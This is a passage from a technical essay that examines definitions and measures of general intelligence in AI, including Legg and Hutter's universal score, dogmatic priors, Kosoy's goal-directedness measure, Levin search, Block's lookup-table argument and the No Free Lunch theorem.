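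They argue that every well-known definition fails. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments, and they cite the No Free Lunch theorem in support. They call the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it equates human breadth with generality. OpenAI's definition appears twice in their table of failed definitions, once wrongly credited to Morris and colleagues. They call it inconsistent in one entry because it covers only economically valuable work, and impossible to assess in the other because the list of tasks would keep growing.

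Legg and Hutter's Υ is a scale, but the verdict on their work treats it as a target. Υ can rank two agents that both fall far short of the maximum, just as a thermometer is useful even though nothing can be infinitely hot. The charge of inconsistency is mainly about a name, since Hendrycks and colleagues could call their subject "human-level AI" without changing any of their tests. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that names matter when they describe the goal of a whole field, because people who believe that humans are general may aim only to imitate them. That is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it does not make the tests less accurate.

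Their own proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which describes an AI that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They consider this closest to Chollet's definition, but they reject the word "general" and see no reason to use human performance as the benchmark. They also expect specialised systems to outperform broader ones. For example, they say an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, because spreading resources over unrelated tasks leaves less for each.

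This fits awkwardly with the definition, which requires the ability to learn every human task. That is broader than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues favour building systems out of specialised parts, and such a system might meet the requirement, but it would then be very general in the ordinary sense.

Speed is also a less precise measure than it seems. One system might learn a game in 20 tries that take a day each, while another needs 20 million simulated tries but finishes in an hour. Which is faster depends on whether the examiner counts tries or hours. A system whose developers had built in the solution would be faster than both. Chollet's formula accounts for such built-in knowledge, but Goldfeder and colleagues offer no formula and refer only generally to efficiency under realistic limits on resources.

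The scope of the definition is the least settled part. In their summary, Goldfeder and colleagues require the AI to surpass people at anything important that people can do. Their formal definition requires it to surpass people at any task, and only tasks beyond human ability have to be useful. Only the formal definition would therefore require it to learn to beat people at yo-yo tricks. They admit that they do not define utility or importance. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria, but leave the choice to others because they think it hardly affects their argument.

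The weight given to each task affects the measurement. Suppose one system learns a new surgical procedure in a week and a new board game in a year, and another does the reverse. Neither ranks higher until someone decides how much surgery counts compared with board games. Most people would favour surgery, so "important" has an advantage over "a wide range", which gives no reason to prefer either. But people would disagree about poetry and advertising, and wages would settle the matter only for those who accept them as a measure of importance. Muehlhauser's earlier suggestion to weight tasks by their relevance to "our concerns" had the same weakness.

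By their own third requirement, Goldfeder and colleagues have not yet made their definition assessable. Legg and Hutter at least specify a weight for every environment once someone has chosen the reference machine. Among the human-based definitions, Hendrycks and colleagues' comes closest to this. They list abilities and assign each a percentage, but accept that other percentages would be just as reasonable.

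## Whether goals and weights can be chosen to make any behaviour intelligent

In a goal-based definition, someone has to choose the goals or how much weight each one gets. They might be able to choose them so that any behaviour looks intelligent. There is a fairly good answer to this worry about goals, but the worry is much more serious for weights, as Hutter himself helped prove.

### A goal for every policy

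For any policy, we can define a reward that is 1 in each round until the agent departs from the policy, and 0 from then on. The policy is then optimal, and any policy that behaves differently gets less reward. This works for the coin player who always says 2, and also for a stone, if lying still counts as an action.

Legg and Hutter's formula prevents this simple version of the trick because it sums over every computable environment, so the examiner cannot pick a goal after watching the agent. One of these environments rewards always saying 2, and another rewards always saying 1. Their programs have about the same length on an ordinary computer, so the formula gives them about the same weight, and the stubborn player gains in one roughly what she loses in the other. The informal definition allows the trick because it does not specify where the goals come from.

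In a 2016 essay, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, started from the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and asked how anyone can tell whether a thing has goals. According to Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton*, he borrowed his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends on how an observer relates to it. The observer should credit the system with a goal when it is more useful to think about the system in terms of its outcomes than its mechanism.

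A thermostat passes this test for some people and fails it for others. A resident does best to assume that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, which correctly predicts that the heating will come on if someone opens a window in January. A technician repairing it needs to know about the sensor and the switch. On Dennett's view, there is no further question about whether the thermostat really has a goal. It therefore falls under a goal-based definition of intelligence, but ranks near the bottom, because it has one goal and can reach it in only one kind of situation.

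The case for attributing a goal to the stubborn coin player is weaker. "She wants to say 2" predicts exactly what "she always says 2" predicts, so the goal adds nothing and an observer should drop it. This removes the contrived goals, but it also makes having a goal depend partly on what the observer knows. It would be odd if a person lost her goals because a neuroscientist had learned to predict her behaviour without mentioning any.

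### Measuring whether a goal helps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely, and the mouse knows which. They compare two predictions of its next move. One is a blind guess, which gives each direction a probability of ½. The other assumes that the mouse is after the cheese, with whatever level of skill fits its behaviour best. The score is the average of

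ln(probability from the goal) − ln(probability from the blind guess)

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A system that cannot affect an outcome scores 0 for it, so no policy counts as evidence of a goal in Legg and Hutter's environment that always gives the maximum reward.

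The examiner still has to choose which outcome to look at. Suppose another mouse always goes left. It reaches the cheese half the time, so the cheese does not help to predict its behaviour and it scores 0. But if the examiner asks whether the mouse has goals about its own movements, "it wants to go left" predicts every move, and the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues concede that every policy that involves no chance is maximally directed towards its own actions if the examiner allows any goal. The outcome therefore has to lie some way beyond the behaviour, as the cheese does. For the same reason, they see little value in measuring a language model's goals about the text it produces.

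This mild restriction seems enough to answer the complaint that any behaviour achieves some goal. But a thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one would also score perfectly on each decision. MacDermott and colleagues set out to detect goals, and a system can pursue a goal very consistently without being at all intelligent.

### How doing nothing can come close to the maximum

The weights in Υ depend on the reference machine, the computer on which the examiner measures the length of programs. For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal computer can run programs written for another if it first gets a translator, so switching machines changes the complexity of a string by no more than the length of a translator. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting sequences that uses the same weights as AIXI, is similarly robust. The number of mistakes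 it makes on a computable sequence is limited by a multiple of that sequence's complexity, so a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes.

Leike and Hutter showed that agents have no such guarantee. A predictor learns the right answer whatever it guesses, while an agent learns only what follows from the action it takes. If its initial weights lead it to avoid an action, it may never learn that the action was harmless.

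Leike and Hutter exploited this with a construction called the dogmatic prior. It starts from any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. It then defines a special environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing. Once the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there, which they call going to hell. A computer can check whether the agent has departed from the policy, so the special environment belongs in the sum, which here covers a slightly wider class of environments than in the original definition.

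Suppose the special environment has 100 times as much weight as the ordinary mixture. Every environment still has some weight, so the weighting is legitimate, and some universal computer produces it. If an agent has done nothing so far, both possibilities predicted everything it has seen equally well, so the odds are still 100 to 1 that any action leads to hell. If it acts, it can expect at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, or just under 0.01. If it expects 0.3 from continuing to do nothing, it should continue. AIXI with these weights would do nothing unless it came to expect almost no reward from doing nothing, and nothing it saw while inactive would change the odds.

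AIXI always has the highest score for the weights it uses. With suitably dogmatic weights, AIXI does nothing for so long that the discounted rewards after that point hardly affect the score. A policy of always doing nothing can therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum. With other weights, so can any other computable policy, including outputting 2 forever.

It is even easier to give AIXI itself a low score. Leike and Hutter put nearly all the weight, say 99%, on an environment where everything depends on the first action. The first action that ordinary AIXI would choose leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other leads to a reward of 1 forever. With these weights, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, however foolishly it behaves afterwards. If the weight is 99.9%, no policy can score between 0.001 and 0.999, so the score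 depends almost entirely on the first action. Conversely, an AIXI with dogmatic weights can score close to the minimum under ordinary weights, because its own weights may make it follow a terrible policy.

Leike and Hutter also found weights that make every policy optimal for agents that care about only a fixed number of rounds. If a hidden fair coin decides, before each round of a two-button game, whether the buttons swap functions, nothing the player does affects her chances. They describe a universal computer that scrambles the agent's actions in this way for as long as the agent cares about rewards, so all policies do equally well.

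If we drop the weights and rank one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, no agent ranks above any other. For any two policies that differ, there is a computable environment that gives the first a reward of 1 forever from the point where they diverge, and the second a reward of 0. Either policy can be the first, so each does better than the other in some environment.

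### Chess at three bits

Less extreme machines can also overturn a ranking. In the toy comparison between Deep Blue and the table learner, the first simple game had a complexity of 3 bits and chess had 12. Suppose the examiner switches to a computer that has the rules of chess built in as a basic instruction, so that chess takes 3 bits and the first game takes 12.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Deep Blue's reward | Table learner's reward |
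|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simple game | 12 bits | 0.00024 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second simple game | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Chess | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.125 | about 0.022 |

The learner used to lead by about 550 to 1. Deep Blue now leads by nearly 6 to 1, although both systems play exactly as they did before. Deep Blue is still useless at two games out of three, so the formula now ranks the narrower system higher, which Legg and Hutter wanted to rule out.

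A difference of nine bits caused this, because each bit doubles or halves a weight, so nine bits change it by a factor of 512. When theorists say that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant, they are thinking of long strings, to which a translator of a few hundred bits adds little. But Υ puts nearly all its weight on environments with short descriptions, where a few hundred bits is an enormous difference.

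The problem also affects tests of real systems. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compares language models with an ideal predictor based on one very small universal computer. Its results held up when the budget and weighting changed within the same family of machines. But the paper acknowledges that a different, arbitrarily chosen machine could change the scores and most of the rankings, especially when descriptions are only tens of bits long.

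### Whether some computers are more natural than others

One objection is that these machines are absurd, since no ordinary computer has hell built into it. Leike and Hutter agree that people should regard their machines as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and an ordinary one. The reasoning is that if a machine gives very strange environments short descriptions, at least one of the translators should be long.

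Leike and Hutter give upper limits on the lengths of the translators for their own machines. In the table below, m is the number of rounds the agent cares about and ε is the level to which its prospects must fall before it abandons the dogma.

| Machine | Extra bits to run it on an ordinary machine | Extra bits to run an ordinary machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambles the agent's actions | a constant + complexity of m | m |
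| Dogmatic about one policy | a constant + complexity of the policy + complexity of ε | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

Requiring short translators works well against the scrambling machine. If the agent cares about a million rounds, that machine has no program shorter than a million bits, which makes it clearly different from an ordinary computer. The requirement works badly against the dogmatic machine, because the second translator takes only 7 bits with ε at 0.01, and the first is long for a complicated policy but very short for "do nothing". The requirement would therefore stop someone from rigging the weights in favour of an elaborate policy, but not in favour of idleness.

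Leike and Hutter themselves object that the requirement only moves the choice, because someone must still decide which machine is the ordinary one. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to avoid this decision. He imagined moving at random from one universal computer to another, with a move more likely when the translator between them was short. He looked for the machines where this walk would spend most of its time in the long run, which could reasonably have been called natural, but the walk has no stable long-run distribution.

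Averaging over all machines, instead of choosing one, still requires choosing how much confidence to place in each machine at the start. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, works out this approach for prediction. His ideal predictor spreads its initial confidence over every universal computer and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. Young proves that any such average is itself the ordinary Solomonoff predictor for some single machine, so averaging adds no options beyond those already available by choosing one machine.

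For prediction, the choice of weights soon stops mattering. If the predictor gave the true source of the data a weight of 1/1,024, its total extra error is less than 10 bits, which over 1,000 examples averages less than 0.01 bits each. Genewein and colleagues hope for something similar in AI generally. They call the simplicity weights "not an arbitrary choice", but accept that the reference machine may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximately universal predictor or agent on it.

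Data can correct a predictor's weights, but it may not correct those of a dogmatic agent, which never performs the experiment that would refute its dogma. Data from other agents that did perform the experiment might help. An examiner scoring agents could also use a large collection of data to determine which environments count as simple. That would be reasonable, but the weights would then reflect what people had thought worth recording.

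Making AIXI explore more does not stop its score, Υ, from depending on the reference machine either. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration to AIXI's method. Averaged over time, its performance approaches the best possible from wherever it finds itself, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous, and it can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where even the best possible performance is terrible. Exploration also leaves the definition of Υ unchanged, so dogmatic weights would still give an exploring agent a very low score.

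Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) draws a more radical conclusion and blames the problem on "computational dualism", his term for treating intelligence as software separate from the hardware. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so he thinks claims about the program alone cannot be objective. He describes agent and environment as parts of one physical system. He also replaces simplicity with "weakness", preferring the policy that rules out the least among those that fit the known cases. "Stop at red lights" is weaker than "stop at red lights and turn left at green ones". A weaker policy is compatible with more of the tasks that might come next, so if all tasks are equally likely, the weakest one has the best chance of working on a new task.

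Bennett's upper limit on intelligence is relative to an "abstraction layer", roughly the distinctions that a given physical system can make. The layer is in one way better than a reference machine, because it is a fact about the system rather than the examiner's choice. But counting all tasks equally is a choice of weights, and the result depends on how the layer divides the world. A layer that distinguishes red cars from blue ones contains more driving tasks than one that doesn't, so driving counts for more. And to compare two systems with different layers, someone must pick a common layer.

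None of these replies identifies a single correct set of weights, and it seems unlikely that one exists. Fixing the weights before anyone knows which agents will take part would still help a lot. A person has to know a policy to rig a dogmatic prior for it, so nobody could work backwards from an agent's behaviour to weights that give it a high score. Weights fixed in advance could still favour one agent by luck, and rivals could still argue about them.

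### Charging for the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a repair that deals with goals and weights together. An observer may explain a policy by any goal and any prior (the initial weights on environments), but has to pay for both in bits. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some goal and some prior for which

K(π′) ≥ K(goal) + cost of the prior + g

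holds for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π. In other words, anything that achieves the goal as well as π does must be at least g bits more complex than the goal and the prior that explain it.

Suppose the goal takes 300 bits, the prior takes 200, and the shortest policy that does as well as the one being scored takes 10,000. Then g is 10,000 − 300 − 200 = 9,500. If someone instead explains a different 10,000-bit policy by the goal of doing exactly what that policy does, the goal also takes about 10,000 bits, so g is about 0. Doing nothing can't score well under any goal, because its own program is very short, and the shortest policy that does as well can't be longer than that.

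Changing the reference machine changes each of these lengths, and therefore g, by a limited amount. If the total change is 500 bits, a score of 9,500 stays at least 9,000, though a score of 300 might disappear. Υ is much more sensitive to the choice of machine because it uses lengths as exponents. In the toy case, a nine-bit change multiplied or divided the weights by 512, but it would change Kosoy's score by only about nine.

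However, her penalty for the prior doesn't account for how complicated a policy the prior enforces. She uses relative entropy, which here measures how far the prior underweights the ordinary mixture of environments. A dogmatic prior that leaves 1% of its weight on that mixture is penalised by less than 7 bits, whatever policy it enforces. For example, suppose an agent recites a random string of 10,000 binary digits from memory, and the prior puts 99% of its weight on an environment that rewards only that string, digit by digit. Any policy that does as well must contain nearly the whole string, so the agent's score is close to 10,000. The natural correction is to penalise the length of the prior's description as well. That description includes the string, so the agent's score falls to about 0.

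### A perfect chess player

Even with this correction, the measure gives perfect chess play a surprisingly low score. Given enough time, a short program can play perfectly by following every line of play to the end. Suppose the rules of chess take 2,000 bits, all of which belong to the goal and the prior, and the search takes another 300. A 2,300-bit policy can then play perfectly, so g is at most 300, however well a player plays.

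The same thing happens with any goal and prior that a computer can calculate, because "work out the best action and take it" adds only a short program to a description of the goal and the prior. Kosoy at first thought that this made the definition useless unless it took computing resources into account. She later noticed that AIXI is an exception. Its prior covers all programs and no computer can calculate that prior exactly, so no computable policy can match AIXI, and its score is infinite. The definition still makes sense without this change, but a large score requires a prior that no computer can calculate exactly.

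Her other version also counts the time and memory used, both in preparing a policy, as in training, and in using it. It counts the logarithm of time, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much as storing n bits. This changes the result for chess, because checking who has won a game is quick but finding the best move by exhaustive search is extremely slow. Suppose the search covers 2⁴⁰⁰ lines of play, close to the common estimate of 10¹²⁰, and each doubling of time adds one bit. The total for the search is now 700 bits beyond the rules, before counting memory. If each doubling adds ten bits, the total is 4,300.

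These figures are upper limits, because the score depends on the least computation needed to play equally well and would fall if someone found a quick method of playing perfectly. The score is also assigned to the quality of play, so two perfect players get the same score however long each takes over a move, whereas Yudkowsky's efficiency condition would distinguish between them.

Someone must also choose how heavily to penalise the use of time and memory, and this choice can decide whether a chess player outranks a system whose skill lies in a large store of knowledge. It is less dangerous than the choice of weights in Υ, because raising the penalties can lower a score by no more than a constant. According to Kosoy, a policy that looks very intelligent when the penalties are low also looks very intelligent when they are high.

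### Whether any of this measures breadth

Kosoy's definition requires only one goal and one prior that make a policy look good. Under the version that accounts for computation, a system could get a high score for chess alone. The table learner copes with many simple games, but its program is short and fast, and the program's length and running time limit its score. Her measure could therefore easily rank Deep Blue above the learner, even though neither machine has changed. Kosoy remarks that for a fixed goal and prior, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power, measured over policies. It measures how hard it is to match the agent's performance on an easily described goal. This is useful to know, but a system can score high without handling a wide range of tasks.

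The version that ignores computing resources does reward range, but indirectly. Any single game with computable rules, such as chess, gives a score near zero. High scores generally require doing well under a prior so broad that no short program can handle everything in it. But the only high-scoring agents easy to name are ideal ones like AIXI, which nobody can build.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that calculating a later version of Kosoy's measure would require searching through all possible goals and all universal computers. They propose a simpler measure, based on how many goals a policy serves. A policy's score is the probability of getting it by drawing a random reward and taking the best policy for that reward, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. A small world with ten locations and four possible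 actions at each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, fixed policies, so a policy that is best for a thousandth of all rewards scores about 1,049. Staying put everywhere scores badly, because it is optimal only when no location is worth leaving.

They also consider sparse rewards, which are available in only a few places, so an agent usually has to travel to collect them. This penalises contrived goals, since a reward for following one particular policy has to specify something at every location. In tests on 10,000 random worlds of this size, they trained simple classifiers to tell optimal policies from random ones. The best predictor was how often a policy stayed where it was. Optimal policies stayed in place less often and kept more locations within reach.

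Every policy is still optimal for some goal, but this measure rates a policy much higher if it is optimal for many goals. This breadth is unusual, though, because one fixed behaviour has to serve all the goals. Someone who always walks to the railway station is well placed to reach many destinations, but that does not show that she could read a timetable and catch the right train. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure that second ability, to do different things as the goal changes.

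## Whether the definition tells specialised search from general capability

With ordinary weights, Legg and Hutter's formula gives Deep Blue a low score, so a goal-based definition can give a low rating to a program that does only one thing. Systems that succeed at many tasks by means few people would call general are a harder problem. Such a system might try every possible program, contain a separate program for each task, or look up all its answers in a table. The informal definition requires only success in a wide range of environments, which any of these systems could achieve in principle.

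### Trying every program

The purest example is Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs every program and checks whatever it prints. A program l bits long gets a 2^(−l) share of the running time. The method suits problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a large number, where checking takes a single multiplication. Levin announced it in 1973, stating the result as a theorem without indicating how the method worked (*Levin's Great Discoveries*, 2011).

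*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits. Suppose a 100-bit program can factor a certain number in 1,024 steps, including the check. It gets 2 steps in phase 101, 4 in phase 102, and the 1,024 it needs in phase 110. By then the search may have used 2^111 steps in all. The number of that last phase, 110, is the program's length (100) plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time (10). *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) uses this sum to measure how hard a single problem is, so that one can ask about Fermat's theorem in particular and not only about theorems in general.

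If the solver is 100 bits long, about twelve characters of text, the search can therefore take about 2^100, or 10^30, times as long as the solver alone. If the solver needed one second, the search could take 4 × 10^22 years, which is trillions of times the age of the universe. *The New AI* points out that this factor does not grow with the size of the problem, so theorists who ignore constant factors can call the search optimal, but the factor still matters to anyone who needs an answer.

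Hutter's algorithm avoids the huge multiplier. It takes about five times as long as the fastest program with a proof of correctness and a proven, easily computed time limit. But it also has to search for those proofs, and the time this may take at least doubles with each extra bit of proof length.

Levin search doesn't fit Legg and Hutter's framework directly, because an agent usually has no quick way to check whether an action was the best one. Hutter mentions a related agent that does better than any other agent limited to time t and size l, but it needs about t × 2^l computing time. Υ measures rewards but not computation, so this agent would get full credit despite the computing time it needs.

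An agent that runs Levin search is general in one sense, but most people take general capability to include finishing in a usable amount of time. A machine that performs a billion steps a second runs about 2^46 steps in a day, enough for Levin search to complete phase 45. If a solver needs 1,024 steps, the search will find it within the day only if it is at most 35 bits long, or about four characters. Unlike Yudkowsky's efficiency condition, Υ does not exclude such a search.

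Levin doubts that the constant factor has to be enormous. He observes that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some quite efficient and quite universal way of guessing. Since each wasted bit doubles the search time, this method would have to waste very few. He poses as an open question whether there is a search algorithm that no other could beat tenfold, even on an infinite subset of cases. The human evidence is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians do not search from scratch. As Levin says, such proofs are the collective work of many minds reading a huge number of papers, and what they read greatly reduces what they have to guess.

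### Many specialists in one box

In 2007, Legg and Hutter objected to IQ tests for machines on the grounds that a bundle of special routines could pass them, and cited a 2003 paper by Sanghi and Dowe on a program that could already pass IQ tests. Bringsjord and Schimanski had proposed calling an agent intelligent if it excelled at all established, validated tests of human intelligence, and later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability. Legg and Hutter replied that adding tests reopens the question of what to test for.

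Their own score, Υ, partly escapes this problem. The type of an IQ question is usually obvious, so a bundle of specialised routines can easily pick the right one. The environments in Υ have no labels, and many of them start out identically. The two versions of the Two Coins Game, for example, look the same until the coins land. A bundle with one routine for fair coins and another for loaded coins can only decide which to use by keeping a tally. It then behaves just like the tally-keeper, which nobody would call a bundle of tricks. The more look-alike environments a bundle can handle, the more it has to learn from experience which routine to use.

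Legg and Hutter's formula covers every computable environment, but this only partly protects it from specialists, because a finite set of environments carries nearly all the weight. Someone who knew that set could write a specialist program for each environment, add a good way of switching between them, and come close to the maximum score. The combined program might fail in every other environment with little effect on its score, Υ. Legg and Hutter had warned that fixed lists of randomness tests are open to much the same trick.

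A bundle of specialised parts can still count as generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AI models that route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. They see this as evidence that such models get their breadth from internal specialisation, and they describe the brain as "a system of systems". Whether the parts can combine matters more than whether they are specialised. A system with separate routines for French, arithmetic and chess is narrower than one that can use all three to explain a chess problem to a French child, even if both do equally well on each subject alone.

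### Looking up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which its side reads like a sensible person's. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. Anyone chatting with it for an hour would think it intelligent, but Block concluded that "the machine has the intelligence of a toaster", as quoted in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013).

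Block concludes that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in how they process information so that only one is intelligent. He allows that an intelligent system may process information differently from humans, and thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, so his question differs somewhat from Legg and Hutter's, which is how much an agent can achieve.

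The table would be too large to build. McDermott limits each of the judge's remarks to 500 characters. With 100 possible characters, that still allows 10^1000 opening remarks, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. He adds that the argument needs a fixed time limit and judges who cannot compare their conversations, since they might otherwise notice that the same table produced them all.

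McDermott also disputes the verdict. He imagines a program that models a human mind, which an automatic process rewrites step by step, without changing its behaviour, until only a table remains. He sees no reason to deny the table any mental states one would grant the original program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to Block on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott's argument makes the toaster comparison look hasty, but it does not help an observer who wants to know how a system will cope after the hour is over, when the program could go on talking and the table could not.

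The agent in Leike and Hutter's proof, which memorises AIXI's early choices and then acts arbitrarily, is a table of this kind. The same method can copy any policy. If the table covers k rounds, its score on the discounted version of Υ differs from the original policy's by at most the share of the total discount that falls after round k. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, that share is 0.95^k, so a table that covers 90 rounds comes within 0.01 of any policy's score, including AIXI's. Even if the environment can send only two signals, the table needs an entry for every possible sequence of them, or 2^90 − 1 entries (about 10^27).

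The discount has the same role here as Block's one-hour limit. The agent might press the same button forever from round 91, whatever happens, and its Υ score would barely change. Legg and Hutter accept such tables because they care only about success. Their position is consistent, and it is the right one for anyone who has to compete with the agent during those 90 rounds. But general capability, as most people understand it, includes coping with situations nobody prepared the system for, and the table's makers prepared it only for what could happen in the first 90 rounds.

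McDermott describes a proposal by Dowe and Hajek to also require that the program be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. This requirement excludes the giant table, and an examiner can check it while knowing very little about how the machine works. It does not exclude Levin search, whose program is tiny. An examiner has to limit both program size and running time to exclude the table and Levin search.

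### One method, many games

Real game-playing programs are harder to classify than these extremes. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and judged them by features its engineers had developed with help from grandmasters. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to judge Go positions from the games of strong human players and then from playing against itself. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by the same method, starting from random play and using no human games. MuZero followed in 2019 and added dozens of Atari video games. It was not given the rules to plan with, so it learned to predict the consequences of its moves.

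| System | How it judged positions | Rules for looking ahead | What another game would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Features largely built by hand | Supplied | Re-engineering by experts |
| AlphaGo | Learned from human games and self-play | Supplied | New expert games, new hand-made inputs and new training |
| AlphaZero | Learned from self-play | Supplied | The rules and new training |
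| MuZero | Learned from its own play | Replaced by a learned model | A game to practise on and new training |

Engineers supplied less at each stage, but they still chose how to present each board or screen to the program. They also gave MuZero a score and, in board games, a list of the legal moves in its current position. DeepMind used the same learning method across games but trained a separate network for each one, so the network that mastered chess could not play Go.

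In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call these newer algorithms more general than Deep Blue, and they are right about the algorithms. But a goal-based score applies to an agent. In AlphaZero's case, the agent could be the finished chess network, which is about as narrow as Deep Blue, or the whole training system, with its computers and tens of millions of practice games, which can master many games if someone sets up each run. Chollet's distinction between a program's skill and the system that produced the program is useful here, because "AlphaZero" can refer to either the program or the system.

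The training system has limits too. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that such methods succeed by exploiting strong structure in a family of tasks. AlphaZero's games have exact rules, clear winners and no hidden information, and the program can play them millions of times at no risk. Running a hospital has none of these features. The step from Deep Blue to MuZero was therefore a real gain in generality, but within a family of tasks that a program can practise safely many times and that have a clear score.

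### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Some critics think general systems are mathematically impossible. In their 1997 No Free Lunch theorem, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally and no method tries the same solution twice.

In a small example, three boxes each either contain a prize or are empty. There are eight possible arrangements, and each is a function that assigns yes or no to every box. A searcher may open two boxes. The fixed searcher always opens the first and second. The adaptive searcher opens the first, then the second if the first had a prize or the third if it did not.

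| Prize in box 1, 2, 3? | Fixed searcher's prizes | Adaptive searcher's prizes |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 0 |
| no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| no, no, no | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both searchers find one prize on average. Adapting to what is in the first box doesn't help because, whatever it contains, each remaining box has a prize in exactly half of the arrangements still possible.

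The tie depends on giving every arrangement equal weight. Suppose instead that simpler arrangements are more common, so that each switch between "yes" and "no" along the row halves an arrangement's weight. The adaptive searcher then averages 1.06 prizes and the fixed searcher 1.00, because "no, no, yes" has one switch and "no, yes, no" has two. If each switch doubles the weight, the adaptive searcher averages 0.89 and the fixed searcher still averages 1.00.

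Bruce Edmonds had cited the theorem against Legg and Hutter, but their reply was correct because their formula does not weight environments equally. The reply does, however, depend entirely on the weights, which in turn depend on the reference machine. The theorem still shows that any system that does better than chance across many problems must rely on some assumption about which problems are likely, and Legg and Hutter rely on Occam's razor.

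The no free lunch theorem does not show that specialists beat generalists. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, a specialist also does no better than blind guessing. It can do better only if some problems count more than others, and in that case a broad system can beat chance too. Goldfeder and colleagues argue separately that spreading resources over more tasks leaves less for each. That argument would be decisive if work on one task never helped with another, but they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and can do harm when they compete for capacity. How well a generalist can do therefore depends largely on how much the tasks of interest have in common, which is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle.

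Levin search is consistent with the theorem. It handles every checkable problem nearly as well as the best specialist, apart from a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. If the answer is a random string of 100 binary digits and the only feedback is whether a guess is right, any fast solver must contain nearly all those digits, which makes it about 100 bits long. The constant factor is then about 2^100, roughly the number of guesses blind search would need. Levin search does better only on problems that have short solvers, so it too relies on an assumption about which problems will come up.

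### Four ways to tell them apart

If a score for breadth is not enough, an examiner could look for other signs of general capability. The most obvious is success on tasks that are new to the system. A bundle of specialists fails this test when no specialist fits the task, and AlphaZero's chess network fails it when the new task is Go. Levin search passes if it has enough time, and the giant table passes if it has an entry for the task. The examiner can see from behaviour whether the system succeeds, but to tell whether a task is new to the system, the examiner needs records of how its developers built and trained it.

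The computation needed for each new task better distinguishes specialised search from general capability. Plain Levin search learns nothing from one problem to the next, so its thousandth problem takes as much computation as it would have if it had come first. Ray Solomonoff noticed in the 1980s that later problems could take less. A solver that reuses parts of earlier solutions can describe the next solution in fewer bits, and each bit saved halves the search. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports experiments in which a system sped up universal search by a factor of 1,000 by reusing its previous solutions, which corresponds to saving about 10 bits.

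*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* shows that, in general, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that past data share with the solution. If a solution takes 100 bits to describe and past experience supplies 30 of them, the search-time factor falls from 2^100 to 2^70, which makes the search about a billion times faster. The paper also proves that a solver under no time pressure doesn't need to learn, because it can find the best answers by brute force. It calls such systems savants and says that scaling up models and computing power could produce them even as benchmark scores rise. It proposes measuring intelligent behaviour by success per unit of time or computation.

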